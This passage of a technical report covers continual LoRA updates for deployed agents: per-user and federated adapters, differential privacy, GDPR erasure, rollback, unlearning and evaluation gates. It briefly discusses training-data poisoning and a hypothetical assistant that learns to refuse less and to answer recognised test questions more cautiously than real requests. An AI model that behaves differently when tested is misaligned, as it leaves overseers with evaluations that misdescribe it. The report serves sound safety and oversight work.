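If each user has a separate adapter, one person's records never enter the weights used to answer another person. This prevents the most direct kind of leak between users, provided that the server loads the right adapter for every request. It also simplifies deletion when somebody leaves, since their data affected only their own adapter.

An adapter for a whole organisation still mixes the data of everyone in it. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out that if a company fine-tunes a public model on its emails, any employee who can query both the original and fine-tuned models may be able to extract parts of those emails. A sales assistant, for example, could learn something from the personnel department's correspondence.

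Even an adapter trained on one person's inbox contains other people's information. The agent could mention a colleague's health problem in an email to a client. Isolating each user's adapter does not prevent this, because the information is in the user's own adapter.

A stolen personal adapter may also be easier to attack than a shared one. It was trained on fewer records, often over more passes, and the thief knows whose records they were. Keeping a separate adapter for each user can also slow learning, as it did in OpenClaw-RL's experiment.

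### Training on users' devices

When the trainer runs on the user's machine, as in *LOCAL*, the adapter learns from only one person. Federated learning lets many people contribute to a shared adapter without handing over their text. Each device trains a copy of the adapter and sends the changes to a server, which averages them and returns the result. Google's Gboard keyboard learns from its users this way.

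The changes can themselves reveal training data, as *Federated LoRA with Sparse Communication* (2024) points out. Devices therefore often add random noise before sending them. This causes a difficulty for LoRA, because the adapter's effect is the product of two matrices. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) writes out what happens when noise N_A enters A and noise N_B enters B:

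(B + N_B)(A + N_A) = BA + BN_A + N_BA + N_BN_A

The last term multiplies noise by noise, so it grows with the square of the noise. For example, suppose each matrix is a single number, with B = 0.5 and A = 0.4, so the correct product is 0.20. Adding noise of 0.1 to both gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, an error of 0.10, and the last term contributes only 0.01 of that error. Adding ten times as much noise gives 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1, an error of 1.9, and the last term contributes 1.0 of it, a hundred times as much as before.

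*Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning* (2024) introduces FFA-LoRA, which keeps A at its random starting values and trains only B, so the noise adds only N_BA. In the example, the error falls from 0.10 to 0.04 at the lower noise level and from 1.9 to 0.4 at the higher one.

Fixing A also corrects an error that arises when the server averages the Bs and As separately. Suppose one device has B = 1 and A = 1, and another has B = 3 and A = 3. Their products are 1 and 9, which average 5, but averaging the Bs and As separately gives 2 × 2 = 4. The two methods agree when every device has the same A.

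Keeping A fixed makes the adapter less flexible, because it can respond only to the input directions that A started with. *Adaptive Selection of LoRA Components in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2026) describes later methods that recover some of this flexibility. RoLoRA and LoRA-A² train A in one round and B in the next, while the paper's own method, AS-LoRA, chooses between A and B separately for each layer. *Federated Low-Rank Adaptation with Differential Privacy over Wireless Networks* (2024) keeps A fixed but starts it with rows at right angles to one another, which reduces the noise further.

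*DEeR* (2024) reports the most worrying result for continuous updating. It tracked the noise while twelve devices trained adapters on endoscopy images. When both matrices were trained, BN_A and N_BA grew every round, and faster under stricter privacy settings. FFA-LoRA removes BN_A but not N_BA. A noise level that seems acceptable after ten rounds could therefore do too much damage after several hundred.

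LoRA can still be the better choice for private training. In the sparse-communication experiments, noise harmed full fine-tuning much more than it harmed the LoRA methods. *Rethinking LoRA* reconciles this result with the amplification problem in a synthetic example, where noise disturbed LoRA less than the full matrix at low noise levels and more at high ones.

### Differentially private training

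Differential privacy turns added noise into a mathematical limit. Consider two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one record. Training is differentially private if, for every set O of possible resulting adapters,

P(adapter from D is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(adapter from D′ is in O) + δ.

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less the record can matter. The small extra term δ (delta) allows for rare outcomes in which the main limit fails. The formula also limits membership inference directly. If an attacker accepts false alarms on 1% of records outside the training data, an ε of 0.1 limits them to finding at most about 1.1% of the training records, whatever method they use. The limit rises to 2.7% at an ε of 1, and at an ε of 10 there is effectively no limit.

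Training adds three steps to the usual procedure:

1. Clip. The trainer computes the gradient for each record separately and shrinks any that is longer than a set limit. With a limit of 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). No single record can then pull the adapter far.
2. Add noise. The trainer sums the clipped gradients and adds random numbers from a bell curve. Their spread is a fixed multiple of the clipping limit, so they can hide any one record's contribution.
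3. Account. From the amount of noise, the number of steps and the share of the data used in each step, the trainer calculates the ε and δ of the whole run.

Ran and colleagues tested this on the Llama-2 adapters. The table gives the loss on held-out text, where lower is better, and the AUC of the best attack:

| Privacy setting | Loss, news | Loss, conversations | Loss, medical questions | Best attack, range over the three |
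|---|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 1.098 | 1.041 | 0.950 | 0.721 to 0.775 |
| ε = 10 | 1.223 | 1.080 | 1.090 | 0.525 to 0.539 |
| ε = 1 | 1.256 | 1.093 | 1.134 | 0.515 to 0.527 |
| ε = 0.1 | 1.969 | 1.255 | 1.473 | 0.510 to 0.531 |

All three settings reduced the attacks to little better than guessing. On the medical questions, the typical probability the model gave the correct next token fell from 39% to 34% at an ε of 10, and to 23% at an ε of 0.1. Training also took 7 to 31 times as long. Ran and colleagues conclude that differential privacy is impractical for real deployment. However, at an ε of 10 the damage was small on conversations, which are the data closest to an agent's.

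Differential privacy with ε = 10 stopped all fifteen attacks, even though that setting provides almost no formal privacy guarantee. An operator could reasonably use it as a practical defence, but a better attack might succeed.

#### A year of private updates

The guarantee weakens each time the same person's data go into another update. If every update has an ε of 0.1, simple addition gives 365 × 0.1 = 36.5 for a year of daily updates. The advanced composition theorem gives a lower total for k updates in exchange for an additional δ′:

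ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

With k = 365, ε = 0.1 and δ′ set to one in a million, the two terms are about 10.0 and 3.8, for a total of about 13.9. The δ values of the individual updates also add up. Since e^13.9 is about a million, this total guarantees almost no privacy over the year, even though each day's update looked very well protected. Accounting methods designed for Gaussian noise may give a somewhat lower figure.

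To keep the year's total at 1 under the same theorem, each daily update would need an ε just below 0.01, about a tenth of the value that did the most damage in the table. Monthly updates allow a looser setting, since twelve updates at 0.1 add up to only 1.2. The noise also does less harm when more people contribute to each update, so an operator with a million users can use stricter settings than one with a hundred. Rejected candidates can also count toward the total. If the operator trains three candidates a day on the same data and releases the best, a cautious calculation would include all 1,095 training runs a year.

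These totals depend on what counts as one person's data, which here means everything one user contributes across all sessions and updates. The definition Ran and colleagues use protects a single entry in the dataset. As Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues explain, the protection for a group of entries weakens in proportion to the group's size. If each entry has an ε of 0.1, a user who supplies 20 entries a day has an ε of 2 per day and, by simple addition, 730 for the year. To protect all of a user's data, the trainer has to clip that user's combined contribution to each update.

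Someone whose data enter only one update is much better protected, because later updates that do not use those data add nothing to that person's total privacy loss. The definition does not cover a person whom many users mention in their emails, and clipping by user does not limit that person's total influence.

Differential privacy also conflicts with personalisation. It ensures that each person's data barely affects the result, but a personal adapter is useful only if it depends on its user's data. A sensible approach is to learn habits common to many users in a shared adapter trained with differential privacy, and to keep individual preferences in isolated adapters or notes.

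### The right to erasure

*Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data deleted. The organisation responsible must delete the data "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies. For an agent's users, the most likely grounds are that they have withdrawn consent, they have successfully objected to the use of their data, or the operator no longer needs it. The five groups of exceptions include legal obligations, legal claims and some research.

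An adapter trained on a conversation may still contain personal data after the stored conversation is deleted. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a trained model counts as anonymous only if the risk is insignificant that anyone could extract personal data from it or obtain such data through queries, using any means reasonably likely to be used. Authorities decide this case by case and may expect less testing for an internal model than for a public one.

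Adapters like those Ran and colleagues attacked would probably struggle to qualify as anonymous if they had been trained on private records. A personal adapter is even less likely to qualify, because the EDPB does not consider a model anonymous if it is designed to provide personal data from its training set. If an adapter is not anonymous, a deletion request may extend to its weights, and the surest way to comply is to retrain it without the person's data. The EDPB mentions techniques that try to remove data after training, but lists them among measures that go beyond what the law requires.

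If an operator unlawfully trained a model on personal data, an authority can order it to erase part of the dataset, all of it, or the model itself. The authority has to keep the order proportionate and may consider whether retraining would solve the problem. Separate daily adapters with a record of their training data would help the operator show which versions the unlawful data had affected. If each version continued training from the last, however, the data would also have affected every later version.

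The opinion also says that, when judging what users could reasonably expect, authorities may consider whether a user's data changed the service only for that user or for all customers, which favours isolated adapters. The EDPB also suggests waiting a reasonable time between collecting data and training on them, so that people can exercise their rights first. OpenClaw-RL's frequent updates leave almost no time for this.

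Organisations already find it difficult to delete data even when no adapters are involved. For the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), 32 authorities collected answers from 764 organisations. The authorities found that some organisations had problems deleting data from back-ups, and that some anonymised data poorly when they should have deleted them. An archive of old adapters resembles a set of back-ups, except that an organisation cannot search the weights for a person's name.

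The EU's data protection rules may become looser. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the member states agreed on a joint position on 21 October 2026. According to Cybernews' *EU AI data plan could open Europeans’ data to Big Tech*, the position would treat the use of personal data for AI as a legitimate interest, which does not require consent. The privacy group noyb opposes the change, and the European Parliament has not yet taken a position. Under current law, people can object when a company relies on legitimate interest, and a successful objection is a ground for erasing their data.

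### Protecting data while still testing the adapter

The people who run an evaluation gate want to see the data that these protections hide. They would look at a candidate's training examples to find out why it failed, and at many examples together to catch planted ones like those of Qi and colleagues, which looked harmless one by one. But the operator never receives the text in federated training, and with isolated adapters it may hold the text but have no right to let its staff read it.

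The EDPB expects an operator who claims that a model is anonymous to document who tested it, how, and with what results, and lists membership inference among the attacks to try. Testing for membership inference requires real training records to compare with records that weren't used in training. An operator who deletes each day's conversations after training can no longer run this test on that day's adapter, but keeping them for testing means holding more personal data for longer.

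Invented secrets, called canaries, avoid some of this conflict. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues planted made-up sentences in the training data and measured how well an attacker could recover them. An operator could do the same in every update without keeping anyone's messages. But the results would apply only to text that resembles the canaries. A real secret that a user repeats in twenty emails may be much easier to extract.

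Clipping each user's contribution helps with safety as well as privacy, because it limits how far one hostile user can push the adapter. The noise added for privacy, however, makes safety problems harder to detect. Suppose users' devices test each candidate adapter on the users' own tasks, and the operator receives only a noisy count of users for whom the agent took a harmful action. At an ε of 0.1, the standard noise moves such a count up or down by 10 on average. If the agent wrongly deleted files for five users in ten thousand, the operator could not tell that count from zero.

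## Measurements of switching versions and undoing an update

Some faults will get past the tests, and then the operator has to undo an update that is already in use. Engineers call this a rollback, and it can involve several tasks of very different difficulty. Restoring the old weights takes moments. Conversations in progress are harder to repair because they hold intermediate results that the faulty version computed. If good updates followed the bad one, the operator will want to remove only the bad one. Changing the weights also cannot recover a file that the agent has deleted.

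### Restoring the weights

If the adapter is unmerged, the serving program loads the old file in place of the new one, and the model has exactly the weights it had before the update. In the agentic test-time training experiments, this swap took under 100 milliseconds.

Subtracting a merged adapter may not restore the original weights exactly, because the computer rounds the results. Suppose it keeps three significant digits of each weight. Merging adds 0.017 to a weight of 0.996, and the computer rounds the result from 1.013 to 1.01. Subtracting 0.017 then gives 0.993 rather than the original 0.996. To undo a merge, the operator should therefore reload a clean copy of the base weights.

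An operator who restores an old adapter also needs to restore the settings used with it, including the earlier threshold of any monitor recalibrated for the new version. If training will continue from the restored version, the operator also needs the optimiser's state from that version. AdamW, for example, calculates each update using two running averages for every weight, so two adapters with identical weights can learn differently from the same data.

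### Conversations in progress

As a language model processes a conversation, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, called its key and its value. The model compares later tokens with the keys to find which earlier tokens are relevant, then combines those tokens' values. The KV cache stores the keys and values so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token.

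Swapping the adapter does not update the key-value cache, so after a rollback the restored version continues from keys and values that the faulty version computed.

Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026) found in *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* that a cache can carry behaviour from one model to another. They asked two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash to look up a value in a long list and reply with only that value. The base version, which had only been pretrained, usually repeated the question and scored 0%. When it used a cache that the fully trained version had built from the same text, it scored 91% on lists of about 2,000 tokens, with its weights unchanged. A cache from a harmful adapter might likewise carry harmful behaviour into the restored version, but they did not test this.

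The safest course is to discard the caches and reprocess every conversation with the restored version. Whether this is necessary depends on how much the weights have changed.

#### How much an old cache matters

Teams that train models by reinforcement learning often keep the old cache after updating the weights. *Olmo 3* (2025) and *Motif 3* (2026) both describe changing the weights while the model is partway through an answer. *Olmo 3* reports up to four times the throughput "without hurting accuracy". *PipelineRL* (2025) describes a similar system but acknowledges the risk of keeping the old cache, and says that recomputing it after each update would be somewhat slower. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) measured the error with 32,000 tokens of text and a cache ten updates old. The KL divergence from a fresh cache was small, about 0.0007, but the error was still 5.7 times what numerical noise alone would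 produce.

Experiments on adapters found larger effects. In *LiveLoRA*, keeping the old cache changed the most likely next token in 8.0 to 17.3% of cases, with a KL divergence of about 0.03 to 0.04. In a stress test with 100 updates, the token changed in 35.4% of cases. However, these updates were random numbers whose size the experimenters chose, not changes an adapter had learned. A single reinforcement learning step usually moves the weights very little, but a nightly update of many steps could move them much further.

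In *CacheReforge*, Cao, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested adapters they had trained through successive updates. They counted a cache as safe if the KL divergence was at most 0.05, the top token agreed at least 99% of the time, and the task score fell by no more than 0.01. The old cache was safe in 37 of 72 combinations of update and conditions. In another 18, the model had to recompute some of the layers that the update affected, and in the remaining 17 it had to recompute all of them. Keeping an old cache could also erase most of the adapter's gain from the update.

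The software records which adapter version produced each layer's part of the cache. It measures how far the adapter's weights have moved since then and multiplies this distance by the layer's sensitivity, which the operator must calibrate beforehand for each model and type of work. When the product reaches 1, the layer needs recomputing. Over a series of updates, this rule reduced the mean KL divergence by 92.4% compared with keeping the old cache, while recomputing 5.44% of layers.

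The rule uses distance rather than age, so it should suit rollbacks. If the operator returns to the version that built a cache, the distance falls to zero, and the cache is valid again for any text the model read before the bad update.

#### Rebuilding the cache with LiveLoRA

*LiveLoRA* can rebuild the cache exactly, apart from rounding, because it restricts what the adapter may change. The adapter sits only in the model's last block, which is its final group of attention and MLP layers. All the earlier blocks stay frozen, so each token reaches the last block as the same list of numbers u whichever version is in use. The A matrices for keys and values are also fixed, and only B changes between versions. Before an adjustment for the token's position, its key is

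key = Wu + sBAu,

where s is a constant scaling factor. The software stores Wu and Au for every token. When a new version arrives, it multiplies the stored Au by the new B and adds the result to Wu. If Wu is 2.0, Au is 0.5 and s is 1, changing B from 0.4 to 1.0 moves the key from 2.2 to 2.5. Each calculation starts from the stored base numbers, so rounding errors don't build up over many updates. A rollback is the same calculation with the old B.

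The software then runs the latest token through the last block again to get new scores for the next token. It starts using the new adapter, cache and scores at the same time, so the model never answers from a mixture of versions. If the conversation has grown in the meantime, the software rejects the prepared switch. If something fails before the final step, the old version stays in use.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one GPU:

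| Conversations | Tokens in each | Switching with LiveLoRA | Reading everything again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,048 | 17 ms | 41 ms |
| 1 | 32,700 | 18 ms | 919 ms |
| 32 | 8,192 | 66 ms | 4,534 ms |

For 32 conversations, the switch was 69 times faster, but most of the gain comes from confining the adapter to the last block. Because everything below that block is frozen, the model can rerun the conversation through the last block alone. In a separate test, this took 15 milliseconds, compared with 10 for LiveLoRA. The restriction may also limit what the adapter can learn, which the experiments did not measure.

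LiveLoRA also makes each new token slightly slower to produce. LiveLoRA estimates that if an 8,000-token conversation grows by more than about 600 tokens between updates, reprocessing the whole conversation takes less total time than using its method. An operator who updates nightly would therefore get a shorter pause but save no computation.

The shorter pause could still help in an emergency. At the rates in the table's last row, rereading 10,000 conversations would take one GPU about 24 minutes, while LiveLoRA would need about 20 seconds.

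Rebuilding the cache leaves the faulty version's replies in the conversation, and the restored version may imitate them. The operator may have to cut such conversations back to the point where the faulty version took over, or warn the user.

### Removing one night from a month of updates

Suppose an adapter trains every night for 30 nights, each time starting from the previous night's version. After night 30, the operator learns that somebody planted bad data in the training set for night 12. The saved adapter from night 11 is clean. Returning to it immediately removes the influence of the planted data, but also discards what the agent learned from the good data on night 12 and everything it learned on the 18 nights after that.

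Subtracting the change made on night 12 doesn't work, because the later updates built on it. Suppose an adapter has one weight, and each night's training moves it halfway towards the value that suits that night's data. After night 11 the weight is 0. The best value for night 12's data is 8, so the weight moves to 4. The best value for night 13's data is 2, so it moves from 4 to 3. Subtracting the 4 that night 12 added gives −1, but skipping night 12 would have given 1. Training on night 13 had already removed half of night 12's change, so subtracting the whole change removes that half twice.

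#### Training again from the last clean version

To keep what the adapter learned on later nights, the operator can return to the version from night 11 and retrain on nights 12 to 30 without the planted data. This repeats 19 of the 30 nights of training, and the operator must still have the data from those nights.

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) showed that such a replay can be exact. During the original training, the software logs the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates, and saves checkpoints. The replay starts from the last checkpoint before the unwanted examples and replaces each one with a zero-weight dummy, so the rest of the schedule doesn't shift. On Pythia 2.8B, all 2,775,208,960 parameters and the optimiser's state matched, bit for bit, those of a separate run that gave the unwanted examples zero weight.

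The log took 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint. However, the operator has to set up logging before training starts, and X tested exactness only on single GPUs with fixed software.

A replay costs least when the unwanted data are recent and close together. If m unwanted examples lie at random points in a training run, the earliest is on average 1/(m + 1) of the way through. The expected share of the run to repeat is therefore about

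m/(m + 1).

On average, the replay covers half the run when one example is removed and 95% when 20 are. When X removed a random 5% of the examples, the replay took 3,136 seconds, nearly as long as the original run's 3,183. If a shared adapter trains on everyone's conversations, erasing a person's data as the law requires will therefore take longest for people who used the agent regularly.

#### Keeping the data apart from the start

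Sharded training reduces the computation needed for a replay. In SISA, which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced in 2021, the trainer divides the data into separate shards, trains a model on each and combines their answers. If the operator divides the users into five equal shards, data that one user planted affect only one shard's model. Repeating 19 nights of training for a fifth of the users takes about as much computation as 3.8 nights for all of them. But, as *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) points out, answering takes more computation as the number of shards grows, since every model has to process each question. Each model also learns from only a fifth of the users.

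*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) presents S3T, which can remove data without immediate retraining. S3T divides each shard into slices and trains the LoRA weights of one layer at a time. It trains one layer on slice 1, the next on slices 1 and 2, and so on, keeping the layers already trained frozen. To remove slice 3, the operator switches off the LoRA weights of every layer trained on it and keeps those of the two layers trained earlier.

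That also loses the slices after slice 3, so S3T trains several copies with the slices in different orders. If slice 1 must be deleted, a copy trained in the order 2, 3, 4, 1 keeps the other three slices. Over 1,000 deletion requests on the image collection CIFAR-10, SISA took 2.8 times as long as S3T, and retraining after every request took 25 times as long. On Llama models with up to 13 billion weights, training layer by layer gave roughly the same quality as ordinary fine-tuning.

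S3T fits nightly updates poorly because the nights arrive in a fixed order. If the operator groups the 30 nights into five slices of six, night 12 falls in slice 2. After removing night 12, a copy trained in calendar order keeps only the first six nights, fewer than going back to night 11 would keep. A copy trained on the slices in the order 3, 4, 5, 1, 2 keeps 24 nights, but the operator couldn't finish training it until the month ended.

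### Adapters generated from editable text

A different approach keeps the agent's lessons as text and generates the adapter from them. In *vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a supervisor model writes feedback after each failed attempt. A hypernetwork (a network that outputs weights for another network) then generates a rank-8 LoRA adapter from the agent's instructions, some examples and the recent feedback. Each new adapter replaces the last. To remove a lesson, an operator could delete its text and regenerate the adapter without further training.

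With the method, Qwen3-4B solved 64.7% of ALFWorld tasks on the first attempt and 92.7% within ten attempts. When the feedback went into the prompt instead, it solved 78.8% within ten attempts.

Wen and colleagues build on Text-to-LoRA, which generates adapters from task descriptions, and Doc-to-LoRA, which generates them from documents. They also cite extensions to code repositories and agents' written skills. The hypernetwork that generates the adapters needs suitable training too. Agents using adapters from Doc-to-LoRA's ready-made hypernetwork solved almost no tasks until Wen and colleagues trained it further on agents' attempts.

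The experiments measured task success but did not test whether deleting an entry removes its effect. Some of the effect might remain, because the supervisor reads earlier feedback when it writes new feedback, so a bad entry can influence later ones. The system also keeps only a limited number of recent entries, so a month of lessons might not fit.

For the bad data on night 12, the options compare as follows:

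| Method | What the agent keeps | Training needed afterwards | What it requires in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to night 11 | 11 nights | None | A saved adapter for each night |
| Train again from night 11 | Everything except the planted data | 19 nights | Saved adapters and the training data |
| SISA with five shards of users | Everything except the planted data | Equivalent to 3.8 nights | The same, and five adapters running for every request |
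| S3T in calendar order | 6 nights | None | Layer-by-layer training |
| S3T in the order 3, 4, 5, 1, 2 | 24 nights | None | An extra copy, finished after the month ends |
| vSFT | All other entries still in the text store | None | A trained hypernetwork and a record of the text |

### What a rollback cannot reverse

Rolling back an adapter does not undo the actions an agent has already taken with it. If the faulty version sent an email or paid an invoice, the operator has to find that action and compensate for it separately. OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update in 2025, for example, could not undo the advice the model had already given. Finding the affected actions is much easier if the agent's log includes the adapter version for each one.

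A fault can also remain in the agent's notes after a rollback. MetaClaw's library of written skills stays in place when the adapter changes, so a bad skill written while the faulty version was running would go into the restored version's prompt. The operator has to restore the notes from the same date as the restored adapter or review everything written since.

The hardest problem is the training data that the bad version helped to produce. In the 30-night example, every conversation after night 12 took place with an agent that had learned from the planted data. A replay could leave out all the planted data and still train on replies influenced by it. Excluding all the later conversations would avoid this, but the agent would have only the first 11 nights and the good data from night 12 to train on.

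A compromise is to keep the parts that depend least on the agent, such as files users wrote themselves and results that a separate program has checked. *Motif 3* tags each attempt in its training data with the version of the weights that generated it. Tagging live conversations the same way would show the operator which ones to review.

### Storing every version

On Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-16 adapter for all the attention and MLP matrices has about 42 million weights, or 84 megabytes at two bytes each. A year of daily versions takes up about 31 gigabytes. That is trivial for one shared adapter, but a million users with their own adapters would need about 31 petabytes. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storage would cost about 60 cents a month per user by the end of the year. With rank-1 adapters, each user's archive would be about 2 gigabytes after a year.

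Saving the optimiser's state with every version would increase total storage about fivefold, because AdamW keeps two averages for each weight, typically at four bytes each. An operator could save the state less often and accept a longer replay.

Keeping fewer versions also reduces storage. Fourteen daily, eight weekly and ten monthly versions make 32 adapters, or 2.7 gigabytes per user. But with fewer versions, the nearest clean one may be older. If it is from night 7 instead of night 11, the operator has to repeat 23 nights instead of 19. The operator must also delete old versions that contain data it has to erase, so a longer archive means more files to check after each erasure request.

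### When the base model is replaced

Archived adapters are useless without the base model they were trained for, so an operator who changes the base model has to keep the old one to be able to roll back. During the changeover, both models may need to be in memory at once.

Caches are also less reliable across a change of base model. Tao and colleagues ran updated models on their predecessors' caches and measured the share of answers that were right with a fresh cache but wrong with the old one. With 32,000 tokens of text, the share ranged from 0.53% for one update of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to 78.30% for an update of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The total score can hide such losses. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the old cache made 13 of 49 correct answers wrong but 24 wrong answers right, so accuracy rose. An operator therefore has to test each change of model separately and compare individual answers.

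The adapters themselves need retraining. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, estimate that retraining 2,000 adapters at four hours each would take 8,000 GPU-hours. Their method shortens this by starting from

α × (change in the base model) + β × (old adapter),

with the change in the base model compressed to the adapter's rank. A search program tries 20 combinations of α and β on a small set of test examples and picks the best. Training then starts with a strong penalty for moving away from this starting point, which prevents the adapter from losing what it already knows, and relaxes the penalty later.

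Xu and colleagues tested ReLoRA on six language tasks with Llama 3.1 8B. It took 5,437 minutes in total, including the search, compared with 12,628 for training new adapters from scratch, so it was 2.32 times as fast. Its average accuracy was 89.9%, compared with 88.8% from scratch. Continuing to train the old adapter on the new base was 1.89 times as fast as training from scratch and reached 89.2%, so most of the time saved comes from reusing the old adapter.

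The paper's headline figure is an 8.9-times speed-up in reaching 91% accuracy on one task, the language-inference test MNLI. It reports that training from scratch took 255,328 seconds to reach that accuracy, but elsewhere it lists the complete run from scratch on the same task at 2,791 minutes, or about 167,000 seconds. Reaching 91% should not take longer than the complete run, so the overall speed-up of 2.32 times is safer to use.

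The change of base model was also mild. Xu and colleagues simulated it by training the same model further with a rank-64 LoRA adapter, which kept every matrix the same size. If a provider releases a model with different dimensions, the old adapter's matrices will not fit, and there is no simple difference between the two base models to compress, so the operator would have to train again from stored data. The tests measured accuracy on ordinary tasks, so they do not show whether a readapted agent still refuses harmful requests.

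## Experiments with gates that accept, shrink or reject an update

An evaluation gate can accept a candidate update, reject it, or release a weaker version of it. With a LoRA adapter, the operator can weaken an update by scaling the weight change BA. Multiplying it by 0.5, for example, applies half the change. Researchers have tested a few such gates, mostly over short series of updates.

### Why a safety evaluation expires

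The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains why a single test before release is not enough for a system that learns. An outside evaluator, such as a government safety institute, tests a model and writes a report, which is useful because users then get the same model. If the weights keep changing, the report soon no longer describes the model people are using.

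The article describes a hypothetical programming assistant that passes its tests and then learns from its users for six months. The assistant could become less safe without anyone attacking it. Security researchers might teach it how to exploit software flaws. Users who object to a refusal often have a good reason, so the assistant might learn to refuse less. It might also learn to recognise test questions and answer them more cautiously than ordinary requests.

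These are thought experiments, but the loss of refusals fits what Guo and colleagues measured when they trained adapters on harmless material. If the model is constantly retested, the operator has to keep the test sessions out of the training data, because a model trained on them may simply learn to pass the tests.

A gate partly solves the problem, because users again get the version that the operator tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also suggests limiting how far a deployed model may drift from its tested state, and retesting it automatically if it drifts further.

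### STABLE's three scores

In *STABLE* (October 2025), Hoy and Celik add a gate to SEAL, the system in which a model writes its own training text. The gate tests the model with questions about passages it learned earlier, which serve as anchors. It then calculates a forgetting score f for the new LoRA edit and compares f with a budget. The operator chooses one of three scores. In their definitions, "old" means the model without the new edit and "new" means the model with it.

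The first score counts **lost correct answers**. Another language model marks each answer right or wrong, and EM (exact match) is the share it marks right:

f = max(0, EM_old − EM_new)

The budget in the main experiment was 7%. With 14 or fewer anchor questions, a net loss of one correct answer already exceeds it.

The second score measures **lost confidence**. Each model answers the anchor questions and calculates how many bits per token it needs to encode its own answer, where p(x_t) is the probability it gave to token t:

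bits = −(1/T) Σ log₂ p(x_t)

f = max(0, bits_new − bits_old)

The budget was 0.08 bits per token, which lets the typical token probability fall to about 95% of its earlier value. A model that becomes confidently wrong can pass this test, because the score doesn't measure whether the answers are correct.

The third score is the **KL divergence**. The new model writes the answers, and both models then score the same tokens:

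f = (1/T) Σ [log₂ p_new(x_t) − log₂ p_old(x_t)]

This estimates KL(new‖old), and the budget was 0.7 bits per token. *RL's Razor* found that the opposite direction, KL(old‖new), predicted forgetting better.

If an edit is over budget, the gate searches for the largest factor between 0.1 and 1 that it can multiply the edit by to bring it within budget. It first tests 0.55. If that passes, it tests 0.775, and if 0.775 fails, it tests about 0.66. Five such tests narrow the factor to within about 0.03. If no factor passes, the gate rejects the edit.

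This search relies on forgetting falling steadily as the edit shrinks. *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors* (2026) warns that checking a few points does not establish this.

#### Results

Hoy and Celik trained Qwen2.5-7B on eight randomly chosen passages in sequence and repeated this 12 times for each setting. The first edit in each run had no earlier passages to protect, so each gate judged 84 edits:

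| Score | Budget | Accepted in full | Shrunk | Rejected | Total gain in accuracy | Drift from the original, bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 7% | 43 | 41 | 0 | +0.397 | 1.39 |
| Correct answers | 10% | 51 | 33 | 0 | +0.330 | 1.46 |
| Confidence | 0.08 bits | 34 | 50 | 0 | +0.216 | 1.35 |
| Confidence | 0.06 bits | 23 | 59 | 2 | +0.147 | 1.84 |
| KL divergence | 0.7 bits | 60 | 15 | 9 | +0.154 | 1.56 |
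| KL divergence | 0.5 bits | 42 | 25 | 17 | −0.201 | 1.46 |

The answer-based gate produced the largest gain, although the final models had drifted by similar amounts. Hoy and Celik conclude that the choice of score matters even when drift is the same. If so, a drift limit like the one the Oxford article proposes would not be enough by itself.

The total of +0.397 is the sum of the gains on all eight passages, so average accuracy rose by only five percentage points, from 33.5% to 38.5%. For each score, Hoy and Celik's main figures use the better of two evaluations, which their appendix shows had different budgets. The accuracy on a single passage has a standard error of about five to ten points. If the passages are treated as independent, the final totals for the best answer-based and KL-based gates differ by only about one standard error.

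Hoy and Celik report no run without a gate, so their results cannot show how much forgetting the gates prevented, if any.

### Checking the adapter file first

Some faulty adapters can be found without asking the model a single question. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, studied adapters that people had shared publicly and that others might merge into their own models. Their audit makes two checks:

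1. The base model named in the adapter's settings must exactly match the one in use.
2. The adapter must make a real difference to the weights. The audit squares every change in the weights, adds the squares and takes the square root, and the result must exceed 1.0.

The audit covered 80 adapters from public search results, 40 for a Llama model and 40 for a Mistral model. Six passed. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 listed a different base model and 11 made almost no change. Many of the 41 may work well with their own base model, so the pass rate mostly shows how easy it is to pick the wrong file.

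An operator that trains its own adapters could encounter both faults. A training run that fails silently can leave B close to its starting value of zero, and the base model may change between updates. But the threshold of 1.0 may be too high for small nightly updates, because one sound adapter reached only 1.07.

Passing the audit did not make adapters safe to combine. When Aharon and colleagues merged four that had passed into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at full strength, accuracy fell by 10.5 points to 60.3% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and by 18.3 points to 44.5% on HumanEval, a programming test. Halving each adapter's change raised the scores to 70.5% and 56.1%. Shrinking the adapters sacrificed little benefit here because they had provided little to begin with. Used alone, only one clearly improved the ability it was meant for, by one point.

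The audit also caught a fault that a short behavioural test missed. One adapter had been trained for Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.1. Adding it to the four sound adapters lowered the GSM8K score from 61.5% to 38.1% in a rerun. On the test's ten short prompts, the faulty adapter's KL divergence from the base model was only 0.10, compared with 0.42 for the sound mathematics adapter. A KL limit strict enough to reject the faulty adapter would therefore have rejected the mathematics adapter too.

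### Choosing which abilities to protect

*STABLE* protects only what the model learned from earlier edits. Its anchors would not reveal that the model had become worse at programming or more likely to answer harmful requests.

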